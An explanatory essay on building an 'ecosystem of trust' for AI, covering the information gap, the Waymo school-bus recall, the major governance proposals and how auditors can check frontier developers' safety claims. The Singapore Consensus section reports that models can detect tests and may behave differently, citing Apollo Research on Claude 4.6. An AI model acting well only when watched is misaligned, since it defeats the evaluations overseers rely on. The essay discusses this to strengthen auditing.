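# Building an "ecosystem of trust" for AI: what it requires and how it has been proposed

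## What an ecosystem of trust for AI means

An ecosystem of trust for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of institutions that lets people outside an AI company find out whether the company deserves their trust, and that imposes consequences on the company when it does not. Its usual components are independent audits, records that auditors can check, shared reports of accidents and malfunctions, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and public bodies with the power to investigate and punish. The European Commission used the phrase in a 2020 policy paper, and a group of researchers led from Cambridge used it in 2021 for their own proposals.

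### The information gap

An AI developer knows how it trained a system, which tests it ran and which problems it left unfixed. A hospital that buys the system, or a government deciding whether to regulate it, knows mostly what the developer chooses to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, have only public information and public products to work with. When a developer does let outsiders see more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. In these cases, the developer can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results are published.

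*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored the makers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, and the average was 40 out of 100. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happened to their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, according to the research team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team had since changed its criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, so the two averages are not directly comparable. A low score also does not prove carelessness, because the index measures what a company discloses, not how well it tests. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests thoroughly but publishes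 nothing from one that publishes nothing because it did not test.

Careful developers are at a disadvantage when buyers cannot check safety claims. Suppose two developers sell similar systems and make the same safety promises, but only one spends months on testing and delays its release when a test goes badly. Buyers will not pay extra for care they cannot see, so the careful developer has higher costs and a later release but cannot charge more. Economists call this adverse selection, because the market favours developers who skimp on safety. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI markets are prone to it. Shahar Avin, who led the 2021 Cambridge group, said in a statement from the University of Cambridge that governments and the public must be able to tell apart "the trustworthy, the snake-oil salesmen, and the clueless". He argued that until they can, developers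 are under heavy pressure to cut corners.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how buyers behave in such a market. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who had no information about quality used AI too little when most of the systems were good and too much when many were bad. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not a second score for the quality of its data, helped them avoid the bad systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. Even participants who saw both scores handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost roughly a fifth of what they could have earned. The experimenters supplied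 the scores, so participants did not have to consider, as real buyers do, whether a seller was misrepresenting a system's quality.

Publishing more would narrow the gap but not close it. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things private, such as users' data and trade secrets. They also withhold details that could help someone misuse a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Much of what they could publish would make sense only to specialists. So someone has to examine this information on the public's behalf, and the public has to decide whether to believe them.

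### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is the willingness to rely on a person, organisation or system that could let one down. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) treats this risk as a precondition for trust. For example, a loan officer who uses an AI credit score trusts it only if a wrong score could hurt the bank and the officer knows that the score might be wrong. In the paper's account, trust also always concerns a particular expectation, called a contract. A passenger may reasonably trust a driverless taxi to stop at red lights without knowing what it will do behind a school bus.

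Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify relying on a person or system, including competence, reliability and honesty. It is a property of that person or system, while trust is an attitude that other people hold. Either can exist without the other, since people trust a charming fraud but may not trust a competent stranger.

Warranted trust is trust justified by the trusted party's actual trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller give a stricter, causal definition, under which trust is warranted only if a change in the system's trustworthiness could change how much the user trusts it. Their example is a well-designed interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so a user who trusts a polished product will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, that user would still trust it. *A Systematic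 Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction between trust caused by trustworthiness and trust that matches it by coincidence.

This distinction determines what an ecosystem of trust should aim for. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls for "well-calibrated" trust, with confidence in proportion to the evidence. On this view, an audit succeeds if it lowers public trust in a bad developer. Philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word here, but people still have to decide whom to rely on and when.

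What counts as evidence of trustworthiness depends on who or what is being trusted. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) separate trust in artefacts from trust in people and institutions. Trust in an artefact rests mainly on competence and reliability, such as whether a brake works and whether it works every time. Trust in people also rests on their motives and integrity, since people at the firm that makes the brake can hide a test result.

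The two kinds of trust are hard to separate with AI because developers keep changing their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Someone who adopts an AI system therefore relies on what the company will do next month as well as on what the software does today. Software tests provide only part of the evidence they need, and the rest has to come from the company's record, its incentives and its willingness to let outsiders examine its work. Motives are the hardest to assess, and Avin and colleagues consider them mostly beyond the reach of the mechanisms they propose.

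### Why an ecosystem

Most people could not judge whether an aircraft is safe, yet they fly. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues uses air travel as its model for trust in AI. It argues that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. Passengers do not need to be able to judge the aircraft themselves as long as somebody competent has inspected it and had the power to ground it.

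The aviation example has limits, some of which the report acknowledges. One footnote cites then-recent airliner crashes as a reminder that even a seemingly robust system needs constant vigilance, and another cites revelations about engineering and management culture at Boeing. In those cases, passengers' trust was partly unwarranted, and they had no way to know it. Outside scrutiny of older technologies often began only after major disasters, as the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues observes. Aviation had time to develop such scrutiny within one industry, but AI is changing faster and is entering many industries at once.

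The word "ecosystem" is used because no single institution does this work in aviation, and none could do it for AI. Auditors can examine confidential material, but they need the developer to have kept an audit trail, a log of what it did during development and use. Even a good audit before release will miss faults that appear only when millions of people use the system. Incident reports and bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) can catch some of those. But a company that reports its own failures looks worse than rivals that stay silent, so voluntary reporting tends to stop unless a rule or a trusted go-between protects those who report. A government can make and enforce such a rule but may lack the technical staff to check compliance, while auditors have the staff but no power to compel anyone. Avin and colleagues write that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the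 auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

### One fault, followed through

In a working ecosystem, an outsider notices a fault, the developer reports and repairs it, an independent auditor checks that the repair works, and a regulator steps in if it does not. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has been through most of this sequence since the autumn of 2025.

The fault affected how Waymo's cars responded to school buses. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. A car running it could stop for a school bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while children were still boarding. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers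 use to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

Waymo wrote that its own monitoring had detected the first known case, on 22 September. Outsiders also found cases. An Atlanta television station aired video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October in response to a media report, according to the radio station WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind highly likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, later recorded 19 incidents.

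Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed the recall report, which covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The auditor's step seems to be missing. Waymo said the update had passed "successful validation" but named no outside party that had checked it. In practice, the Austin school district did the checking. Its officials told the regulator that five of the district's 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured them of a software fix, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

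A later case shows how hard the auditor's job would have been. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents independently of the regulator. The worker made the mistake, which may have been unrelated to the fault that Waymo had repaired. An auditor who tested only the new software could have passed it and missed the problem. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine whole organisations, including staff and procedures, and not just models.

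On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The regulator has not yet concluded that the repair failed, but almost a year passed between the end of the update and a formal inquiry into its adequacy. An independent check in November 2025, with access to Waymo's driving data, might have given an answer much sooner.

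Waymo's violations are also relatively easy to detect. Its cars break the law in front of witnesses, and some school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing their stop arms. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the user is usually the only witness and may not know the advice was bad.

### Five conditions

Anyone who wants to build an ecosystem of trust, or to judge whether one exists, can look for five things.

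- Checkable claims. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues calls a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if people can bring evidence for or against it. "We updated every affected car by 17 November" meets that standard. A promise to act in society's interests does not, until someone spells out what would break it.
- Access. Outsiders need to see enough to test the claim, and for AI that often means confidential material: training records, internal test results, systems that the company uses but has not released. Austin's school district could manage without Waymo's cooperation. Most people who want to check an AI developer cannot.
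- Independent checkers. They need expertise, and they must be able to report bad news without suffering for it. Jacovi and Miller note that experts can serve as proxies for people who cannot assess a system themselves, but that deciding which expert to believe is again a matter of trust between people.
- A flow of findings to the public. A confidential audit may improve a company's conduct, but users and buyers cannot adjust their trust to findings that never reach them. They need at least the conclusion, its scope and how sure the auditor was.
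- Consequences. Something has to happen to a developer that fails a check or makes a false claim, whether customers leave, insurers refuse cover or a regulator orders a recall. Otherwise the careless developer keeps its cost advantage even after everyone knows that it is careless.

Even where all five hold, some matters will remain uncertain because, as the 2020 report acknowledges, not every important claim can be verified. The report also calls on governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

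## The main proposals and how they differ

None of the main proposals for an ecosystem of trust meets all five conditions, partly because they had different aims. The European Commission wanted Europeans to use more AI. The 2020 and 2021 papers were meant to let outsiders check developers' claims. The UK government hoped to build an industry that sells such checks, while "regulatory markets" were meant to let elected governments keep control of a technology that few officials understand. Scientists who met in Singapore in 2026 warned that some of the necessary checks do not yet exist.

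### Trust through law: the European Commission

The phrase "ecosystem of trust" comes from the European Commission's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a white paper that set out policy options for public comment. The Commission proposed an ecosystem of trust to supply rules and an ecosystem of excellence to supply money and skills, with a target of more than €20 billion of AI investment a year across the EU. It called building the ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself", but also intended it to make citizens confident enough to use AI and give companies the legal certainty to develop it.

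The Commission reasoned that people fear being powerless against opaque algorithmic decisions. It named lack of trust, alongside shortages of investment and skills, as a main reason AI was not spreading faster. It argued that clear rules would raise trust and that more trust would lead to wider use, but it did not demonstrate the second step. Wider use would also not show that the trust was warranted.

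The case for legal certainty was more concrete. EU laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection already applied to AI, but they left gaps. Outside a few sectors, it was unclear whether product safety law covered software sold on its own. It was also unclear who was responsible if someone other than the manufacturer added AI to a product after its release. Some member states were also acting on their own. Denmark had a prototype "data ethics seal", Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, and a German advisory commission wanted five levels of regulation. A company selling across the EU could have faced different rules in each country.

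The Commission took its idea of trustworthiness from an expert group it had set up, which published guidelines in April 2019. These contained seven requirements:

- human control over the system
- safety and technical reliability
- protection of privacy and sound handling of data
- openness about the system and how it works
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
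- clear responsibility for what the system does

More than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on the guidelines. Their feedback showed that existing law already covered several of the requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission therefore proposed binding duties on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. For example, a developer would have to record how it chose its training data and sometimes keep the data itself for inspectors. None of these duties corresponded to the requirement about society and the environment.

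To avoid burdening small firms, the Commission wanted to impose the duties only on high-risk applications. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a risky sector, such as health care, transport or energy, and its use there was also risky. A hospital's appointment-booking system would not qualify, because a fault in it would rarely hurt anyone. AI that affects recruitment or workers' rights would always count, whatever the sector, as would remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. This test works best when somebody knows what a system is for. A general-purpose chatbot can draft a letter or interpret a blood test, and its developer may not have planned for either use.

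Before a high-risk application went on sale, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a procedure the EU already uses for many products. Assessors could test the system and examine its algorithms and training data. The Commission suggested giving this work to "notified bodies", organisations that member states designate to check products. If a system failed, the developer would have to fix it, for instance by retraining it in the EU. The Commission recognised that systems which keep learning might need repeated assessments, and it wanted national authorities to continue monitoring them after release.

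Developers of lower-risk systems could volunteer to follow similar rules in return for a quality label. Once a company joined, the rules would bind it. The label could reduce adverse selection, as long as careless developers could not get it.

Public authorities would enforce this design, which grew into the EU's AI Act. The white paper has much less on how the public would learn what assessors found. Users would see a system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy, and perhaps also a label.

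### Verifying claims: ten mechanisms, then seven

Two months after the white paper, Brundage and colleagues published their 2020 report, which focused on how developers could make their claims checkable. More than a quarter of its 59 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google or Intel. The report started from the ethics principles that AI organisations were publishing in large numbers. These principles were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether a company was following them, which led to accusations of "ethics washing".

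The report gives examples of questions that people should be able to answer. A user with a sensitive document to translate wants to know whether it will stay private as promised. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a driverless-car accident. A developer wants to know whether its competitors are following good practice. If developers can verify that their rivals are being careful, each has less reason to rush. This purpose for trust is missing from the Commission's paper.

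The authors proposed ten mechanisms in three groups.

- **Institutions:** third-party audits; red team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses; bounties for finding bias and safety flaws; and the sharing of incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails; interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs; and privacy-preserving machine learning, which trains models while exposing less personal data.
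- **Hardware:** security features in AI chips; precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses; and public funding for academics' computing, so that they can test companies' claims for themselves.

The paper's recommendations were cautious. For audits, it called only for a task force to research how to conduct and fund them. It recommended that developers pilot bounties and that at least one laboratory measure the computing power of a single project in detail. It left it to governments and standards bodies to make these steps mandatory.

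In their 2021 paper, Avin and colleagues cut the list to seven mechanisms by dropping the hardware group. They divided the rest into four that developers carry out internally (red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy protection) and three that depend on people outside the developer (audits, bounties and incident sharing).

A diagram in the paper shows how information would flow to users. Besides dealing directly with the developer, users would receive findings from external actors who evaluate the developer and its systems. The inside mechanisms improve the developer's practices and give outsiders something to examine, while the outside mechanisms give people a reason to examine it.

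Explanation and privacy techniques, two of the inside mechanisms, both have drawbacks. An explanation of a model's output helps only if it reflects what the model actually did, and developers could use explanation techniques to mislead. Among the privacy techniques, federated learning trains a central model on data that never leaves people's own devices. Differential privacy changes the training process so that a model keeps patterns about a population but reveals less about any one person. Both can make development harder or training less efficient. Related methods could help auditors verify a claim without seeing the sensitive data behind it.

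The 2021 paper also addresses the risk that rival companies will break competition law by cooperating on safety. Independent auditors avoid part of this problem because each company can open its records to the auditor without showing them to its competitors.

Motives are the main omission. An audit trail can show that a company delayed a model's release after a bad test result, but not that it will do the same next year, when a rival is about to overtake it. The 2020 report also set aside a developer's values, whether it consults the people its systems affect, and what those people can do if it harms them. Avin and colleagues hoped that better information would influence customers, employees, investors and courts, but none of their seven mechanisms can punish a company.

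### Assurance as an industry: the UK roadmaps

The UK planned to give the outsiders' work to commercial firms. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, set the goal of "justified trust", which is close to warranted trust. It divided the task into an information problem, gathering reliable evidence about whether a system is trustworthy, and a communication problem, presenting that evidence so that people can act on it. A thorough technical audit solves only the information problem if the head teacher choosing tutoring software cannot understand it.

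The Centre expected firms that sell assurance services, such as audits, impact assessments and certification, to solve both problems. Its model was the UK's cyber security industry, which had 43,000 full-time staff in 2019 and added almost £4 billion to the economy. It listed six areas that needed work: demand for assurance, a competitive supply of it, technical standards, a trustworthy profession, regulation and independent research. Regulators would help by writing requirements specific enough for an assurance firm to check. The Centre wanted a thriving ecosystem within five years, by December 2026.

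The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) shows how far the plan had come by September 2025. The government counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed some 12,500 people. Firms that check other companies' systems made up a relatively small part of this market. The government also said the quality of the products and services sold was unclear. No AI assurance certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

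Another weakness was that assurance firms often struggled to get the information they needed, because clients worried about commercial secrets or had never stored the information properly. A firm that depends on its client's goodwill for access cannot easily insist on getting it.

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the procedures that firms use, or accrediting the firms themselves. It decided to start with individuals because technical standards for assurance were still developing. Certifying a procedure too early might imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Accrediting firms would run into the same shortage of standards. The government therefore planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with formal certification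 or registration to follow. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that the consortium now exists and that BCS, the professional body for IT, leads its work on professional standards. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, also reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. This pressure would penalise careless companies even without a new law, although a trade association has an interest in reporting growing demand.

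Neither roadmap would require developers to buy assurance or publish the results. The government treats trust mainly as a way to increase AI adoption and create an export industry. It forecasts the assurance market could be worth more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption fall.

### Regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market that developers would have to enter. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a developer the system would cover. They argue that current regulation has a technical deficit, because governments cannot turn broad aims into technical rules quickly enough. Handing the details to industry bodies creates, in their view, a democratic deficit, because engineers and companies then decide questions of value. For example, an international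 standard on AI bias offers statistical measures for something that judges and juries would decide by weighing law and evidence.

Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit organisations, and requires every developer in the field to hire one. The regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the developer and can fine it. Developers may switch regulators, so regulators compete on price and efficiency. To deter them from competing on leniency, the government measures their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

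In the case of Waymo's school-bus violations, this approach could let a government set a limit on illegal passes and require Waymo to hire a licensed regulator with access to its driving data. The regulator could search the data for violations and order changes without waiting for a television station to broadcast a video. If the violations continued, the regulator could lose its own licence.

Hadfield and Clark work through a harder case, the danger that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. Nobody yet knows exactly how to measure this danger, so an expert group would begin with the general principle that a red-teaming company's methods must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on a model could not help non-state groups make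 specified toxins. The experts would judge what counts as "high confidence" and tighten the criteria as they learned from the early licence-holders.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market of private regulators may not work if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, because so few customers cannot support several competing regulators. This weakens their own example, since few companies build frontier models. Private regulators might also help clients cheat to avoid losing them. Hadfield and Clark cite two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from liability for their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the checks it had delegated. Overseeing five or ten private regulators may be easier than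 overseeing a thousand companies, but a government still needs money, experts and the will to revoke a licence.

How a government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies racing to bring out a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work develops its product *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* causes a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and nobody is checking, companies are better off as a group working safely if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, but competition leads them to do so only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety doubles a company's speed, these thresholds are 50% and about 83%. When *p* is between the two thresholds, companies take risks that leave them worse off as a group, and a good regulator can change the outcome.

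Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay private regulators by default, and withhold payment only if it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. In their model, paying regulators only when they catch an unsafe company fails because companies can see how closely their regulator is looking. Companies behave safely under a good regulator, which then catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in detection, so the companies return to unsafe behaviour. To find what regulators missed, the government would need some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks. The model also assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than frontier AI has.

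California has taken up part of this idea. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that new state laws provide for a registry of AI auditors and for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems. The state is to certify these organisations by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Certification resembles the licences in Hadfield and Clark's design, which also requires developers to hire a licensed body and the government to measure whether these bodies achieve its goals.

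### Safety research as the foundation: the Singapore Consensus

All these designs assume that a competent checker with enough access can tell whether an AI system is safe. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities casts doubt on that assumption. It followed a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. The contributors want a "trusted ecosystem" so that people can adopt AI with confidence and companies have room to innovate without provoking a backlash. They consider safety research central to this because current science does not adequately cover some severe risks.

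Some models can detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would behave as its developer intended. Even with full access, complete independence and the power to ban a product, a notified body or a licensed regulator could still pass a model that behaves well only during tests.

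The research agenda has four parts. The first three are better ways to assess risks, to build safer systems, and to monitor and control systems in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures that prevention misses. The agenda's proposals include secure facilities where outside evaluators can examine models, and a return to hardware, the group that Avin and colleagues had dropped. Suitable chips might let a company, or even a state, prove that it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets.

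The contributors argue that rival companies can share much of this work, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information, because an accident at one company can damage confidence in the whole industry. Sharing is most plausible for research that gives nobody a commercial advantage, such as work on agreed thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Research would not solve every problem, and the Consensus acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On AI-generated child abuse images, for example, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common safeguards. Companies need stronger incentives to use what researchers already know, but the Consensus excludes policy research from its scope and does not design those incentives.

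### The designs against the five conditions

The table shows how far each proposal provides for the five conditions. It covers the proposals as originally written, not the laws that followed.

| Design | Checkable claims | Access | Independent checkers | Findings reach the public | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, European Commission | Legal duties for high-risk uses | Authorities can demand records | Notified bodies and national authorities | User information and a voluntary label; little on assessment results | No sale without passing; enforcement after release |
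| 2020 report and 2021 paper, Brundage and colleagues and Avin and colleagues | The central aim | Audit trails and privacy techniques, if developers cooperate | Auditors, outside researchers and bounty hunters | Outsiders inform users | Left to governments, customers and courts |
| Roadmaps, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and UK government | Standards still developing | Depends on the client; guidelines planned | Commercial firms of uncertain quality | A recognised problem, but no duty to publish | Lost business; existing regulators |
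| Regulatory markets, Hadfield and Clark | Outcomes set by government | A condition of the private regulator's contract | Licensed private regulators | Little detail | Fines for developers; lost licences for regulators |
| Singapore Consensus | Better tests and agreed risk thresholds | Secure facilities for evaluators | Outside evaluators | Shared research and incident reports | Outside its scope |

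The Commission's design has the strongest powers, but its assessors would need tests that the Singapore contributors say are still missing for some severe risks. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would compel developers to pay for checks, which would create the steady demand that the UK's assurance firms lack. It would also need the trained auditors that the UK is trying to produce, and governments able to notice when a private regulator has failed. The audit trails, bounties and incident reports proposed by Brundage, Avin and their colleagues would be useful in all of these schemes, but their proposal relies on someone else to make developers adopt them.

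The proposals are weakest on making findings public. Avin and colleagues centre their design on getting information to users, but they do not require auditors to publish their findings. Under any of these designs, a developer could pass or fail a check while the people relying on its system learned little about what the checker had examined.

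## Auditing an AI developer

In a third-party audit, an independent outsider systematically checks a developer's claims or conduct, often with access to confidential information. The auditor first settles what the claim means and finds the relevant records, then agrees on access with the developer, runs tests and reports the result. If the system later changes so much that the finding no longer holds, the auditor withdraws it.

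An example makes the steps easier to follow. When companies release a new model, they publish a system card describing its behaviour and risks. In it, a developer might write, "We tested this model for dangerous cyber abilities before release and our safeguards held."

### Stating the claim

Nobody could check this claim as it stands. "Dangerous cyber abilities" might mean writing a convincing scam email or breaking into a power company's network without help. "This model" might be the version customers use or an earlier one. "Held" leaves out who attacked the safeguards and for how long. The developer could make the claim checkable by saying, for example, that professional hackers tried for two weeks before release to make the finished product write a working attack on up-to-date software, and failed.

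Safety engineers handle such claims with a method called claims-arguments-evidence. The claim is what the developer wants people to believe. The evidence is test results and other records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to settle with evidence. The result is a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

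*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies this method to cyber attacks. The main claim is that a model lacks abilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, a developer identifies ways the model could help an attacker and turns each into a test task. The developer then sets the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim. Writing out the argument shows where it is weak. If a model fails a practice hacking exercise, for instance, the developer still has to explain why the exercise resembles a real attack.

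According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must also conclude that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer followed a good process, and specify the conditions under which the argument is valid. "We tested this model" describes only a process, and could be true of a model that failed every test. "Our safeguards held" describes an outcome but doesn't specify any conditions.

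An auditor could split the cyber claim into six sub-claims:

1. The developer finished the tests before release.
2. The tests covered the kinds of attack that could do serious harm.
3. The testers brought out the model's full abilities.
4. The safeguards withstood determined attempts to get round them.
5. The developer released the same model and safeguards that it had tested.
6. The developer disclosed the unfavourable results and followed its own rules when it decided to release.

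If any of these is false, the original statement is misleading. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar approach for audits of whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. Auditors would set out to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, instead of running tests and then deciding what the results mean.

### Finding the records

Most of the sub-claims concern past events, so an auditor needs the developer's audit trail. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. By January 2026, there were still no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, also by Brundage and colleagues.

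The kinds of evidence that they want auditors to see suggest what the trail for the cyber claim should contain:

- each version of the model, how the developer trained it, and which version customers received
- the settings at the time of testing and at release, including the model's standing instructions, its filters and the tools it could use
- the test tasks, scoring rules, time allowed and full results, including runs that the testers abandoned
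- known ways round the safeguards, and what the developer did about each
- the release decision, including who made it, what evidence they had, and any objections or exceptions
- later changes to the system and reports of misuse

An auditor needs to see abandoned runs because a developer could run a test five times and keep only the best result. The auditor also needs to know when records were made, since someone could write a tidy account of the release decision months after making it.

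An auditor also has to consider what is missing from the audit trail. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting employees who report omissions. They also recommend compute accounting, which tracks what a company used its computing power for. If a large block of computing time has no recorded purpose, the company may have trained or run a model that the auditor has not seen. Compute accounting is technically difficult, so less thorough audits usually have to accept the company's figures without checking them.

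### Agreeing access

The auditor and the developer then have to agree what the auditor may see. There are four main kinds of access to an AI system:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs to the system and read its outputs, much as a customer does.
- **Grey-box access** gives a partial view of how the system works. It may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it answers.
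- **White-box access** covers the model's full internals, including its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal documents, and versions that have not learned to refuse dangerous requests.

The table applies these distinctions to the cyber claim by showing separately what an auditor can learn from public access, from confidential documents, and from staff and model internals.

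| Sub-claim | Public access | Confidential documents | Staff and model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished before release | Only the developer's word | Dated logs can confirm it, if they are genuine | Staff can explain gaps in the logs |
| Tests covered serious attacks | Partly, if the developer published the tasks | The full task list and the reasons for it allow a judgement | Staff can say what they left out |
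| Testers brought out full abilities | Can reveal missed abilities but not rule them out | Show how hard the testers tried | Tests without safeguards give the best evidence |
| Safeguards withstood attacks | Can disprove it but not confirm it | Show the results of the developer's own attacks | The auditor can attack each safeguard separately |
| Same system released | Cannot confirm it | Version records support it | Comparing the two systems can confirm it |
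| Bad results disclosed and rules followed | Only what the developer published | Unpublished results and decision records can largely confirm it | Interviews show whether practice matched the records |

Public access is better for disproving claims than for confirming them. An outsider who gets the released product to write a working attack seriously undermines the claim that its safeguards held, but a month of failed attempts does not confirm that claim, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Public access is also enough to notice that a document is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. However, an outsider cannot tell from a missing document whether the company skipped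 the assessment or did it and kept it private.

Developers have reason to refuse deeper access, because a leak could expose trade secrets and a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Auditors can reduce these risks by working in the company's offices on monitored devices, or by dividing sensitive material among several people. Brundage and colleagues also describe trials in which the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used software and protected areas of computer chips to run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far these trials have involved only small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal against a company if it has no good reason for it, as auditors in other fields do.

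### Running the tests

An auditor who only repeats the developer's tests can confirm the results and still miss a danger. The developer may have chosen tasks that its model was likely to fail, or attacks that its safeguards were built to stop. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria for failure, and to widen the audit if they find something unexpected. They also recommend that auditors register their questions and success criteria before seeing results, so that nobody can adjust the standard afterwards.

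For the cyber claim, an auditor might first repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check the reported results. It would then run private tests, which have to stay private because a developer that saw the questions could train its model on them. Auditors can include distinctive text in the test material and later check whether a new model has learned it.

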